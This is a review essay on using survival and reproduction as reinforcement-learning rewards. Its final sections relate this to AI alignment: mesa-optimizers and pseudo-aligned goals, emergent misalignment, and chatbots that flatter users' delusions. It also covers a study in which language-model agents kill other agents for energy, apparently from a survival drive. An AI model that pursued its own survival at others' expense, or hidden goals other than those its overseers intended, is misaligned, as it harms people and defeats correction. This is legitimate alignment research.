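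Most reinforcement-learning programs avoid this problem by giving the agent many lives. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent that loses an Atari game returns to the start, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may be too badly damaged to learn from the mistake. An agent's record of experience can never include a permanent shutdown, but it can reveal temporary ones. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that has often been suspended and restarted can infer the gaps from its record, as a person can after a coma.

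Careful reasoning can even mislead an agent about its own chance of survival. In an invented example, an agent on option A thinks the chance of death per step is equally likely to be 0.01, the true value, or 0.001. After surviving 100 steps, it should think the lower figure 71% likely, and after 500 steps, 99% likely. Fewer than 1% of the agents on option A live that long, but those that do will greatly underestimate the danger.

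*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and a newborn agent cannot tell which is which. If it tries an action to find out, it may be unable to undo the result. Some researchers avoid this problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from its current state, but by that standard an agent in Hell counts as successful, because no action there is better than any other.

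Plaut and colleagues group the real ways out into three: assume that every mistake can be repaired, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. A mortal animal can't rely on the first. Its prior knowledge can take several forms:

- A built-in reward can make signs of danger unpleasant before they do any harm, as fear of predators does. Samuelson and Swinkels used the same reasoning to explain fear of snakes.
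- Inherited behaviour can keep an agent away from danger without any learning, as in Ackley and Littman's agents that fled carnivores from birth.
- A model of the world can predict a death the agent has never experienced, if the model draws on something besides the agent's own survival, such as watching others die.

Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike any it has met before. Assuming that knowledge transfers between similar situations, they proved that the agent's average loss of reward per step, compared with the mentor, shrinks to zero over time, as does the rate at which it asks for help. An agent can therefore learn to behave safely without making fatal mistakes itself, although if its mentor is careless, it may do no better.

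*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) added a fear model to a learning program. The model predicts how likely each state is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps, and the program subtracts this probability, multiplied by a "fear factor", from its estimate of future reward. In small test worlds, an ordinary neural-network learner kept returning to catastrophic states throughout learning, while agents with the fear model learned to avoid them indefinitely. In the video game Asteroids, agents with the fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives. However, the model learned from catastrophes the program had already been through, whereas an animal with one life would need to inherit something similar from a lineage in which other animals had died.

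### Executors of adaptations

An animal with an inherited fear may behave as if it wanted to survive, even if it has no such goal. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that organisms execute adaptations and do not try to maximise fitness. Selection on their ancestors left them with mechanisms that respond to present circumstances, whether or not the response still helps. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when it senses danger, which is a good defence against a fox but not against a car.

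Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it met the body's needs in the environment where it evolved, rather than how the salt increases her fitness. They accept that some of these mechanisms pursue goals, but they expect the goals to be immediate ones, such as keeping warm or protecting a baby. They doubt that any computational system could have the goal of maximising its own fitness.

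Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made the same argument in 2007 using the example of taste buds. Sugar and fat were once scarce, so people who liked them left more descendants. The same tastes now lead people to eat more chocolate than is good for them. On this account, many animals, and simulated prey that like food and fear predators, value things correlated with survival rather than survival itself.

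Critics replied that this confuses how an organism works with why it works that way. A chess program executes instructions, but those instructions select the moves with the best expected results, so it is also a maximiser. An organism might likewise maximise its expected fitness but form wrong expectations in unfamiliar surroundings. Defenders answered that this description would fit any behaviour, including suicide, and so would predict nothing.

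Sweet poison can test whether an animal values survival directly or values sweetness as a proxy for it. An animal that eats the poison only because it expects the food to help it survive should stop when it learns the food is poisonous, but one that values sweetness itself should keep eating. People do both, throwing away poisoned food but eating sugar they know is bad for them.

Tooby and Cosmides' argument gives good reason to doubt that animals pursue fitness, but it does not rule out a direct concern for survival. People can't easily predict how many descendants they will have in five generations, but they can imagine their own deaths and take precautions against dangers that no ancestor faced. Avoiding death could therefore be one of the immediate goals that Tooby and Cosmides allow.

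### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward signals are evidence about what people ultimately try to maximise, which he calls basic value. In his example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although it would taste just as good. He argues that the mind represents basic value but cannot observe it directly. He compares this to vision, in which signals from the eye are evidence about how far away an object is but are not the distance itself.

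In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward both defines what the agent estimates and corrects those estimates, but this view separates the two functions. It also explains why people might refuse to press a button that gave them unearned reward signals. The signals would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that a person has learned to disregard.

Ordinary learning rules can still work under this view, with the signal in place of the reward. The estimates converge to the right values if the signal equals the basic value of each step on average and the usual conditions for convergence hold. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 0.6 and produces a signal of 0.4 or 0.8, each half the time. The errors cancel out over many meals. But if a poison with a basic value of −5 always produces a signal of 0.8, tasting it more often will not correct the estimate. de Font-Reaulx gives the similar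 case of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar.

If basic value were survival, an evolved liking for food would be evidence about what keeps an agent alive. The agent would then have a direct concern for survival, and it would refuse sweet food once it knew the food was poisonous. De Font-Reaulx instead defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He does not claim that it is survival, or that anything in the world has to correspond to it. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness and whose psychology would make sense even if nothing were holy.

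This makes it hard to say what a reward signal is evidence of, or when it is misleading. It is even harder for the simulated foragers, because their programs contain a reward and a table of estimates of future reward, but no other quantity that the reward could be evidence of. The view does not describe these agents, though it may describe people, who can correct their desires by reasoning.

Others have objected to similar accounts of human values. In the discussion of *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought*, a critic argues that a person who tries something and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about their own values. The critic also argues that someone who comes to dislike what they once loved has changed, rather than discovered what they valued all along. A comment on *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* describes a sadist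 who feels pleasure when hurting people but does not want to hurt them, and so avoids it. De Font-Reaulx could say that the sadist treats the pleasure as misleading evidence, but this explanation needs an independent account of what the sadist really values.

### Reward as a force that shapes goals

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward need not be evidence about a goal or a goal in itself. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, such as the reward that normally comes from eating pizza over eating the pizza. He expects that most trained agents will not be reward optimizers.

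His argument is about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, which Kanagawa and Doya's agents use. In these algorithms, the reward changes how likely the agent is to repeat an action in similar situations. When a prey eats, PPO strengthens the connections in the prey's network that turned it towards the food. The prey may come to pursue food, or simply to turn towards a certain sensor reading, without representing reward. By the same reasoning, even a reward that depended on survival would strengthen the habits that preceded it and might not produce a wish to live.

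Some theorems that seem to contradict Turner guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy that collects the most reward, but only if the agent tries every action again and again. Turner points out that in the real world, an agent that tried everything would soon kill itself. The theorems therefore do not show that a mortal agent will become a reward maximiser.

The argument's main weakness is that it does not apply to every kind of agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The worm-eating birds in the early experiments are a clear case, because they compare plans by the total reward each would bring and follow the best one. Turner has said that his essay addresses algorithms such as PPO, which these birds do not use.

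*Two notions of a goal* raises a different objection, which applies to any animal that learns throughout its life. Such an animal has to decide whether to return to a food it knows or try one that might be better, so it needs a common measure of how good the two options are. The essay concludes that reward can be the animal's success metric even if reward is not one of the states it pursues.

Agents that plan in order to collect reward will value their survival as much as the reward they expect to get by living, provided their model of the world includes death. If it does not, they may walk into danger to get food.

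## Using survival or descendants as the reward itself

A designer can reward an agent directly for staying alive or having descendants, which removes the need to search for proxies such as a taste for food or safety. But the agent must still learn which of its actions led to the reward, and deaths and births are rare and often come long after the actions that caused them.

### One point for every step alive

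In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a simulated world in which up to 128 agents at a time look for food and water and can fight one another. An agent's only reward is 1 for each step it is alive. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value function in effect estimates how much longer it will live, with distant steps counting for less.

The reward is the same whether the agent eats, rests or wanders away from water, and it changes only when the agent dies. The learning algorithm then has to work out which earlier actions were to blame. In an invented example, a meal adds 50 steps to an agent's life. The table shows how much the meal increases the value of the agent's future:

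| Steps left without the meal | Value without it | Value with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 77.9 | 14.5 |
| 300 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 1.9 |

A starving agent can easily detect the benefit of eating, but for an agent with 300 steps left, the benefit is only a 2% difference, which random variation in lifetimes can hide.

Suarez and colleagues' agents learned to forage because up to 16 of them shared one neural network, so each death trained a network that other agents went on using, and the simulation could run 100 million lifetimes in a week. The agents also learned to explore without being rewarded for it, since crowding made it worthwhile to move away from competitors.

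A later version, *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020), replaced this reward with a penalty of −1 at death and 0 at all other times. That looks like a change from love of life to fear of death, but with the same discount factor the two rewards rank all behaviour in the same way. For an agent that dies after T steps, the returns are

reward for living: (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

penalty for death: −γᵀ

The first is the second divided by 1 − γ, plus a constant. The drop in the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 between the two versions matters more, because it reduces the weight of a death 100 steps ahead from 37% to 0.6%.

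One reward option in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) is a penalty for dying. Another is a list of achievements, such as obtaining a first piece of armour or crossing the whole map, each of which counts only once per episode.

In simulated walking, survival is often one reward among several. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each time step on which a walker had not fallen. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it stood still and collected the bonus. It did best with a bonus of 1. *HuMBLE* (2026), a recent system for robot movement, still includes a constant survival bonus.

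In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding survival alone produces more survival. An agent "survives" by keeping within limits on speed, joint forces and muscle use, and each violation lowers its probability of survival. They trained one set of simulated human bodies with a reward of 1 minus muscular effort, which already includes a full point for surviving, and another set for survival alone. The average survival probabilities were practically the same (0.691 for the first set and 0.683 for the second), and the second set violated the limits more (0.111 per step, compared with 0.082). Dropping the goal of reducing effort therefore did not improve survival, although the test covered only one type of body, with three runs each.

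### The log of the chance of surviving

A constant reward does not distinguish between a well-fed agent and one that is about to starve. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derived a reward that does. The agent's goal is to maximise the probability of surviving many steps. Let p₀ be its chance of surviving the first step, given its state at the time, p₁ its chance of surviving the second, and so on. For a particular course of events, its chance of surviving T steps is

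p₀ × p₁ × … × p_(T−1)

Reinforcement learning adds rewards up instead of multiplying them, but the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(p₀ × p₁ × … × p_(T−1)) = log p₀ + log p₁ + … + log p_(T−1)

Yoshida therefore sets the reward for each step to

r = log p

This is zero when survival is certain and becomes more negative as the danger increases.

The same policy can lead to different courses of events, so the agent maximises the average logarithm of its survival probability across them. Yoshida shows that this average is a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall survival probability, but raising the bound doesn't always raise the probability. Suppose policy X is equally likely to give the agent a 90% or a 10% chance of surviving, while policy Y always gives it a 40% chance. X gives the better overall chance, 50%, but its average logarithm is −1.20, compared with −0.92 for Y, so the agent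 would choose Y. The reward makes the agent avoid gambles even when they would improve its chance of surviving.

Yoshida tested the reward in a three-by-three grid with two objects, one food and the other poison. The agent has a battery that loses one unit per step and gains five from a meal. Its chance of survival is highest when the battery is at 60, and eating poison halves that chance for a step. With these settings, the reward is

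r = −(battery − 60)² / 1,000

with a further −0.69 after eating poison. The effect of a meal depends on the state of the battery:

| Battery | Chance of surviving the step | Reward | Change in reward from one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 | −0.025 |
| 50 | 90% | −0.10 | +0.075 |
| 40 | 67% | −0.40 | +0.175 |
| 20 | 20% | −1.60 | +0.375 |

The agent therefore learns from changes in its own body long before it dies. Yoshida's agents did not know at the start which object was food. With training they lived longer, kept their batteries near 60, and typically ate no poison. Agents that acted at random typically died within 25 steps.

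None of these rewards is positive, so if an attempt ended at death, an agent could get a higher total reward by dying early. The derivation avoids this by summing the logarithms over all T steps, even if the agent dies before the last one. In the experiment, attempts ended at death, but the agents still learned to survive, probably because the states in which they were likely to die also had the largest penalties.

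The more important assumption is that the agent, or its body, knows its chance of survival in every state. Yoshida suggests that evolution might supply this knowledge. An animal would then inherit an estimate of how dangerous each state of its body is, and the estimate could be wrong about a new poison or a new kind of food. Hunger and pain might be rough estimates of this kind, which would make them proxies for survival rather than direct measures of it. Yoshida also accepts that the reward may not be optimal for learning quickly, and he compared it only with random behaviour.

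### Counting copies of one's genes

Neither of these rewards gives an agent a reason to have offspring. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for the number of copies of its genes in the population, a method they call Evolution via Evolutionary Reward. Because their reward function is fixed, they don't have to evolve one or deal with the best reward function changing as many agents learn at once.

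Kinship between two agents is the share of positions in their genomes where they have the same gene:

k(i, j) = matching genes / total genes

At each step, agent i receives the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself:

reward to i = sum of k(i, j) over all living agents j

An agent gets a reward of 1 per step if it has no relatives, and 3.5 if it has two clones and a relative that shares half its genes.

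When the agent dies, it receives a final payment for what happens afterwards:

final reward = K₀ + γK₁ + γ²K₂ + …

Here K₀ is the agent's total kinship with the agents alive at the first step after its death, K₁ the total one step later, and so on. The agent directly values the survival of its genes, whether in its own body or in its relatives, so its future can still have value after it dies. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent has ten clones whose number stays constant. Its future is worth 11 / (1 − 0.9) = 110 if it lives on and 100 if it dies now. For an agent without relatives, the figures are 10 and 0. If the first agent's death allowed its family to support two more members, its future would be worth 120, and dying would be the better choice.

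Calculating the final reward exactly would require continuing the simulation after each agent's death. In a world that can feed 100 agents, with a discount factor of 0.9, getting within 0.1 of the exact value takes 88 more steps. Abrantes and colleagues' learning algorithm, E-VDN, approximates the reward by averaging the surviving relatives' value estimates, giving closer kin more weight. If no relatives survive, the reward is zero.

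### Two worlds and four eras

Both of their test worlds are 50-by-50 grids that start with five unrelated agents. Each agent uses one unit of food per step and dies by the age of 50 steps. An agent can attack its neighbours, and if it kills one, it gets half of the victim's stored food.

In the asexual world, each agent has a single gene and produces exact copies of itself, so kinship is always 0 or 1. In the sexual world, agents have 32 genes and a child gets half of them from each parent, which allows 33 degrees of kinship. Neither world has mutations, and the genes only determine who counts as kin, without affecting an agent's body or behaviour. Any improvement therefore comes from training the neural networks that control the agents, not from selection among genes.

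Abrantes and colleagues describe four eras in the asexual world. In the first, agents learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. In the second, they gathered enough food to reproduce, and violence within families rose as relatives met more often. In the third, they learned to recognise and spare kin, and lifespans peaked. In the fourth, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back, which shortened the average life but enlarged the population. Blocking attacks within one family over 90 test runs made that family smaller, which suggests that the cannibalism helped its genes. The same test before the fourth era had the opposite result.

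Abrantes and colleagues introduced a proxy for fitness that counted the food collected by kin instead of the number of kin alive. They did this to speed up training, because a family that gathers too little food takes a while to lose members. The two rewards are almost equivalent in this world, because larger families collect more food. The four eras appeared with both rewards, but most clearly with the proxy, which also made families learn faster and progress more steadily.

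In the sexual world, where Abrantes and colleagues used the substitute reward, training steadily improved the survival of the founders' genes. Agents there must stand next to another agent to breed, but strangers often attack. They seem to have solved this problem by gathering in one region of the map when they became fertile.

### The contest with an evolutionary algorithm

Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm. CMA-ES generates random variations of a neural network's weights, scores each one's fitness after a trial, and shifts towards the best scorers. The fitness score was at first the total number of family members over time, and later the number alive after 500 steps.

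Both methods ran on 20 processors and trained networks with 23,616 weights. Abrantes and colleagues had a larger network with 244,288 weights, but CMA-ES would have needed about 107 times as much computation to train it, because its computation grows with the square of the number of weights.

E-VDN produced larger populations, longer lives and more births than CMA-ES. The families trained with CMA-ES moved across the map in a diagonal line, which let each patch of food refill before they came back. This worked while they had the world to themselves, but when Abrantes and colleagues put the two best families from each method into the same world for 90 runs, the CMA-ES families consistently died out quickly.

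The result shows that agents can learn well from a reward for gene copies, but not that this reward is better than an evolved one, because the CMA-ES agents had no reward function and learned nothing during their lives. CMA-ES changes behaviour directly and uses one score for a whole trial, while E-VDN learns from every step. A different reward with the same learning algorithm might have beaten CMA-ES too. Abrantes and colleagues also point out that CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where the other agents keep changing.

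### Three rewards for a family

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, build on the biological idea of inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. They add other agents' rewards, multiplied by genetic similarity, to each agent's own reward. They measure genetic similarity as Abrantes and colleagues measure kinship.

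Their experiments use a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. A selfish player always defects. If the players have similarity h, cooperating changes a player's inclusive reward by hb − c, so it pays when

hb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help their kin. In one experiment, 64 agents with different six-gene genomes learned separately how to treat each opponent, without seeing its genes. They came to cooperate with the opponents that the rule predicts, such as those sharing at least four of the six genes when b is twice c. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected. In another experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, but cooperation increased when most of their opponents were relatives.

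The match with Hamilton's rule is expected, since the reward includes similarity. The experiments show that simple learners can find the behaviour this reward favours. They don't test survival or reproduction, because no agent in these games is born or dies.

For worlds with births and deaths, Rosseau and colleagues propose three rewards:

- The longevity reward adds up an agent's similarity to each different genome that still exists, however many agents carry it.
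- The replication reward adds an agent's similarity to each newborn and subtracts its similarity to each agent that dies.
- The combined reward adds up its similarity to every living agent, as Abrantes and colleagues' reward does during life.

An invented family shows the difference. Agent X has the genome 1111. Also alive are a clone of X, two siblings with the genome 1110 (similarity 0.75 to X), and a stranger with the genome 0000. These are the rewards from X's point of view after various events:

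| Event | Longevity | Replication | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.75 | 0 | 3.5 |
| X dies but its clone lives | 1.75 | −1 | 2.5 |
| One sibling dies | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.75 |
| Both siblings die | 1 | −1.5 | 2 |
| A second clone of X is born | 1.75 | +1 | 4.5 |
| A relative with the new genome 1101 is born | 2.5 | +0.75 | 4.25 |

Under the longevity reward, X loses nothing by dying as long as its clone lives, and a slightly altered relative is worth more than an exact copy. An agent that plans ahead would still want some copies as insurance, and Rosseau and colleagues expect it to discover reproduction because no body lasts forever.

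If the program keeps counting forever, including after X's death, the replication and combined rewards favour the same behaviour, just as a reward for living and a penalty for death do. This is because the discounted total of the replication rewards is (1 − γ) times that of the combined rewards, minus a constant. One can still be easier for an agent to learn from than the other. If the program stops counting when X dies, the two rewards can also favour different behaviour.

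Nobody has yet tested these three rewards against one another. Rosseau and colleagues plan to do so in the Neural MMO world, with agents that can reproduce and mutate. They predict an arms race of increasingly complex strategies, and perhaps agents that mediate between two hostile groups to which they are equally related. They doubt that Abrantes and colleagues' experiments showed social behaviour of this kind.

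### What a fair comparison would need

Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward is "given by God" and therefore possible only in a simulation. No animal can count the carriers of its genes across the world, let alone after its own death. The simulated agents also see the kinship of their neighbours and the size of their own family. Without the kinship input, single families were slower to take over the population. An evolved agent might have only indirect signs of kinship, such as smell or having grown up together, and a reward that relied on those signs would be a proxy.

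To find out whether direct rewards are better than evolved ones, researchers would have to change the reward and keep everything else the same. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation would be a good place to start. It already calculates each agent's chance of death, and with one parent per agent, a program could easily work out kinship. Five groups of agents could learn from these rewards:

1. 1 for each step alive.
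2. The logarithm of the chance of survival.
3. The number of living relatives, weighted by kinship, with a final payment at death.
4. Evolved weights for food, movement, and the sight of predators and prey.
5. Evolved weights for all of these, including the first three rewards.

All five groups would need the same senses, newborn networks and learning algorithm, but the learning settings would need to be tuned separately for each reward. The total computing time should include the time spent evolving the weights.

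The fifth group matters most because its reward space includes both the direct rewards and the proxies. If selection reduced the weights for food and predators to zero but kept the weight for living relatives, that would be strong evidence for the direct reward. If selection kept the weights for food and predators, and those weights increased the number of descendants, the proxies would be adding something that counting relatives did not.

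Researchers should count each group's descendants both in separate populations and in a mixed one, since the CMA-ES families did well until they met competitors. They should also vary how long the agents live. If proxies mainly make up for what agents lack the time or information to learn, the advantage of using proxies should be greatest when newborns have only a few thousand steps to learn from, and smallest when agents share a network trained on millions of earlier lives.

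## What evolved rewards suggest about trained AI systems

Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who want food, sex and company, and who use contraception. Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, warn that training an AI system on one objective may similarly produce a system with different goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely heavily on this comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Simulations of evolved rewards can help researchers judge the comparison, because they can inspect both the selection process and the rewards it produced.

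### Base and mesa-objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) first stated the argument in full in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans, actions or other outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A program that compares plans in this way is an optimizer, but a bottle cap isn't, even though it keeps water in, because its designer did the searching.

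Training a neural network is also a search. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its score. If the trained network itself compares plans, it is a second optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

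Evolution's base objective is reproductive fitness, and its mesa-optimizer is the human brain. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an example from machine learning. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data.

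If the network finds the best policy for its own objective, the relationship is

θ* = argmax over θ of 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights and π_θ is the resulting policy. The definition of the optimal reward function has the same structure, in which an outer search scores behaviour and an inner search produces that behaviour by optimizing a different objective.

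### Why a different goal might win

In this formula, a network with another goal could at best tie with one that had adopted the base objective, as red things tied with doors, unless training failed to find the base objective or the network could not represent it.

But real networks have limited time and knowledge, so a proxy may be better for them. Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies as a form of pre-computation, in which the base optimizer works out in advance what is worth pursuing. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Sorg and colleagues make the same argument about bounded agents such as the worm-eating birds.

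A goal that suits a limited agent may stop working when the agent improves. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns enough physics to correct that belief. Booth and colleagues found a related problem in simulations, where reward functions that worked well with one learning algorithm often did badly with another.

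### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. He divides any learning process into three levels. The last column of this table applies his scheme to Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey:

| Level | Humans | AI systems | Simulated prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code | Inherited reward weights and a fixed learning algorithm |
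| Stores what the learner has acquired | Connections between neurons | Network weights | Connections in the policy network |
| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations | Activity in the policy network |

Evolution changes the top level, and each person then acquires values at the middle level during life, whereas gradient descent changes the middle level directly. Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected reward circuits that made them desire it. An AI system trained on human writing will presumably have some concept of human values, which training can then reinforce.

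Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in one environment and released them into another. Each person is a new learner, trained from birth in the environment they live in. People come to want ice cream because their inborn reward circuits respond when they eat it. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He accepts that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

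He argues that a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by creating an inner learner whose training signal left out human values, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervening. The figure of billions comes from assuming two brain updates per second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection.

The simulations suggest that proxies can arise without this enormous ratio. In Kanagawa and Doya's 2024 study, an agent could make only about 25 to 33 policy updates within one generation. The agents still learned from proxies, because their reward functions had no term for fitness and nothing corrected them during life. The ratio matters more for the main question in Pope's essay, whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did once culture could accumulate.

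### Replies to Pope

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that if people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness, everyone would have counted this as encouraging news about AI, so the fact that people don't must be at least somewhat discouraging. This reasoning is correct, but the evidence may be weak. If Pope is right that evolution's two-level process would produce a mismatch between genetic fitness and what people care about anyway, the mismatch is little evidence about a process that works differently.

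According to the same reply, the point about new learners offers little reassurance. If a person's values depend on the details of their upbringing, an AI system's goals may depend just as much on the details of its training, and developers keep changing their data and methods. The reply also cites Steven Byrnes, who commented that the language models of the time could not learn autonomously the way humans do, but expected later ones to do so. A system that kept learning from a fixed reward in unfamiliar conditions would be closer to a person encountering ice cream.

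Another reply is that gradient descent does change the part of the network where goals would be stored, as Pope says, but the score it uses depends only on what the network does. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, which accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that gradient descent and natural selection both blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. In the shielding that Ackley and Littman described, good inborn behaviour protected agents from the effects of bad evaluations, which could therefore spread. A trained network might likewise contain a bad goal that has not yet affected its score, though the simulation does not show how likely this is.

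*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding, because developers and breeders both choose the environment and which behaviour to reward. The essay presents dogs as a fairly reassuring example, since most modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. It concedes that a model can understand human welfare without being motivated by it. It also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Emergent misalignment makes Pope's advice more important but also harder to follow, because a small mistake in what developers reward can affect behaviour well beyond the cases they had in mind.

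*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes that evolution failed at all, arguing that human intelligence greatly increased our species' success by evolution's own measure. That is true so far if success means the number of people, but population size is weak evidence of what individuals want. Bailey's simulated populations could likewise flourish while their members' lives got shorter.

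### Which step the reward searches resemble

In the reward-search experiments, the agent's own learning is the step that resembles training an AI system. Kanagawa and Doya's prey learned with PPO, a gradient method that companies have also used to train chatbots. As Pope would expect, what the prey learned to pursue depended on the rewards they received and their environment.

In this kind of training, gradient descent adjusts the policy directly, without an outer search for a reward function. The closest equivalent to that search is the developers' choice of reward, which they can make by hand, with a reward model trained on human judgments, or with a language model that writes reward code. If developers keep whichever reward produces the best results on some other measure, they are repeating the experiment of Singh and colleagues, and the reward they keep may be a proxy that works only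 for the learners and environments they tested. The essay on selective breeding gives the example of chatbots that support users' delusions because their training also rewards them for being enjoyable to talk to. The developers' choice of a flawed reward is enough to explain this behavior, without assuming a hidden goal.

The experiments give no evidence that a network will develop a mesa-objective. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the researchers supplied the learning or planning algorithm, and the search supplied only the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this arrangement hard-coded optimization and suggest that it might make developing an internal search less useful to a network. They also note that a table that stores a separate output for each input can never be a mesa-optimizer, so the thirsty forager, which uses such a table, cannot be one.

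### A survival test for language models

Simulated prey avoid danger partly because their ancestors' survival depended on it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for similar behaviour in agents without that evolutionary history. They tested eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents competing for resources. Agents could reproduce, but every offspring ran on the same unchanged model, so births and deaths did not select for anything.

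The world is a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. An energy source provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, send messages, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. At each step, the model receives a description of its surroundings and its last three memories, then chooses an action. It receives no instruction to survive or reproduce.

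With plenty of energy and no attacks allowed, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Two other experiments put agents in danger. In one, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units of energy each in a world with no energy sources. In the other, an agent had instructions to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, by either a safe route or a route through poison.

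| Model | Attacked | Attacked after "game" prompt | Did the task, safe route | Did the task, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
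| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The "game" prompt added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's lower attack rate with this prompt as a sign that its attacks without it reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the published averages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks in six trials without the added sentence and one in six with it. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time.

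The same models also behaved differently across the two experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always took the poisoned route when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison, yet it shared its energy in 83% of trials and never attacked. A single survival instinct of varying strength would not easily produce this pattern. Aggression also does not simply increase with model size, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

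### Imitation, cues and instrumental reasoning

Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned self-protection from training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If so, some effects of human evolution reached the models through text, though no one selected them for survival. Human writing also contains plenty of self-sacrifice, so imitation can explain both the agent that kills and the agent that shares. The differences between models would then need another cause, such as the further training each company gives its models.

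The prompts may also have encouraged the behaviour. They included a warning that agents die without energy, an option to "attack and kill", a list of each agent's descendants, and its age as "steps survived". Such details can suggest a story about survival even without an instruction to survive. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording for the attack option in preliminary tests and saw similar behaviour, but the other cues remained.

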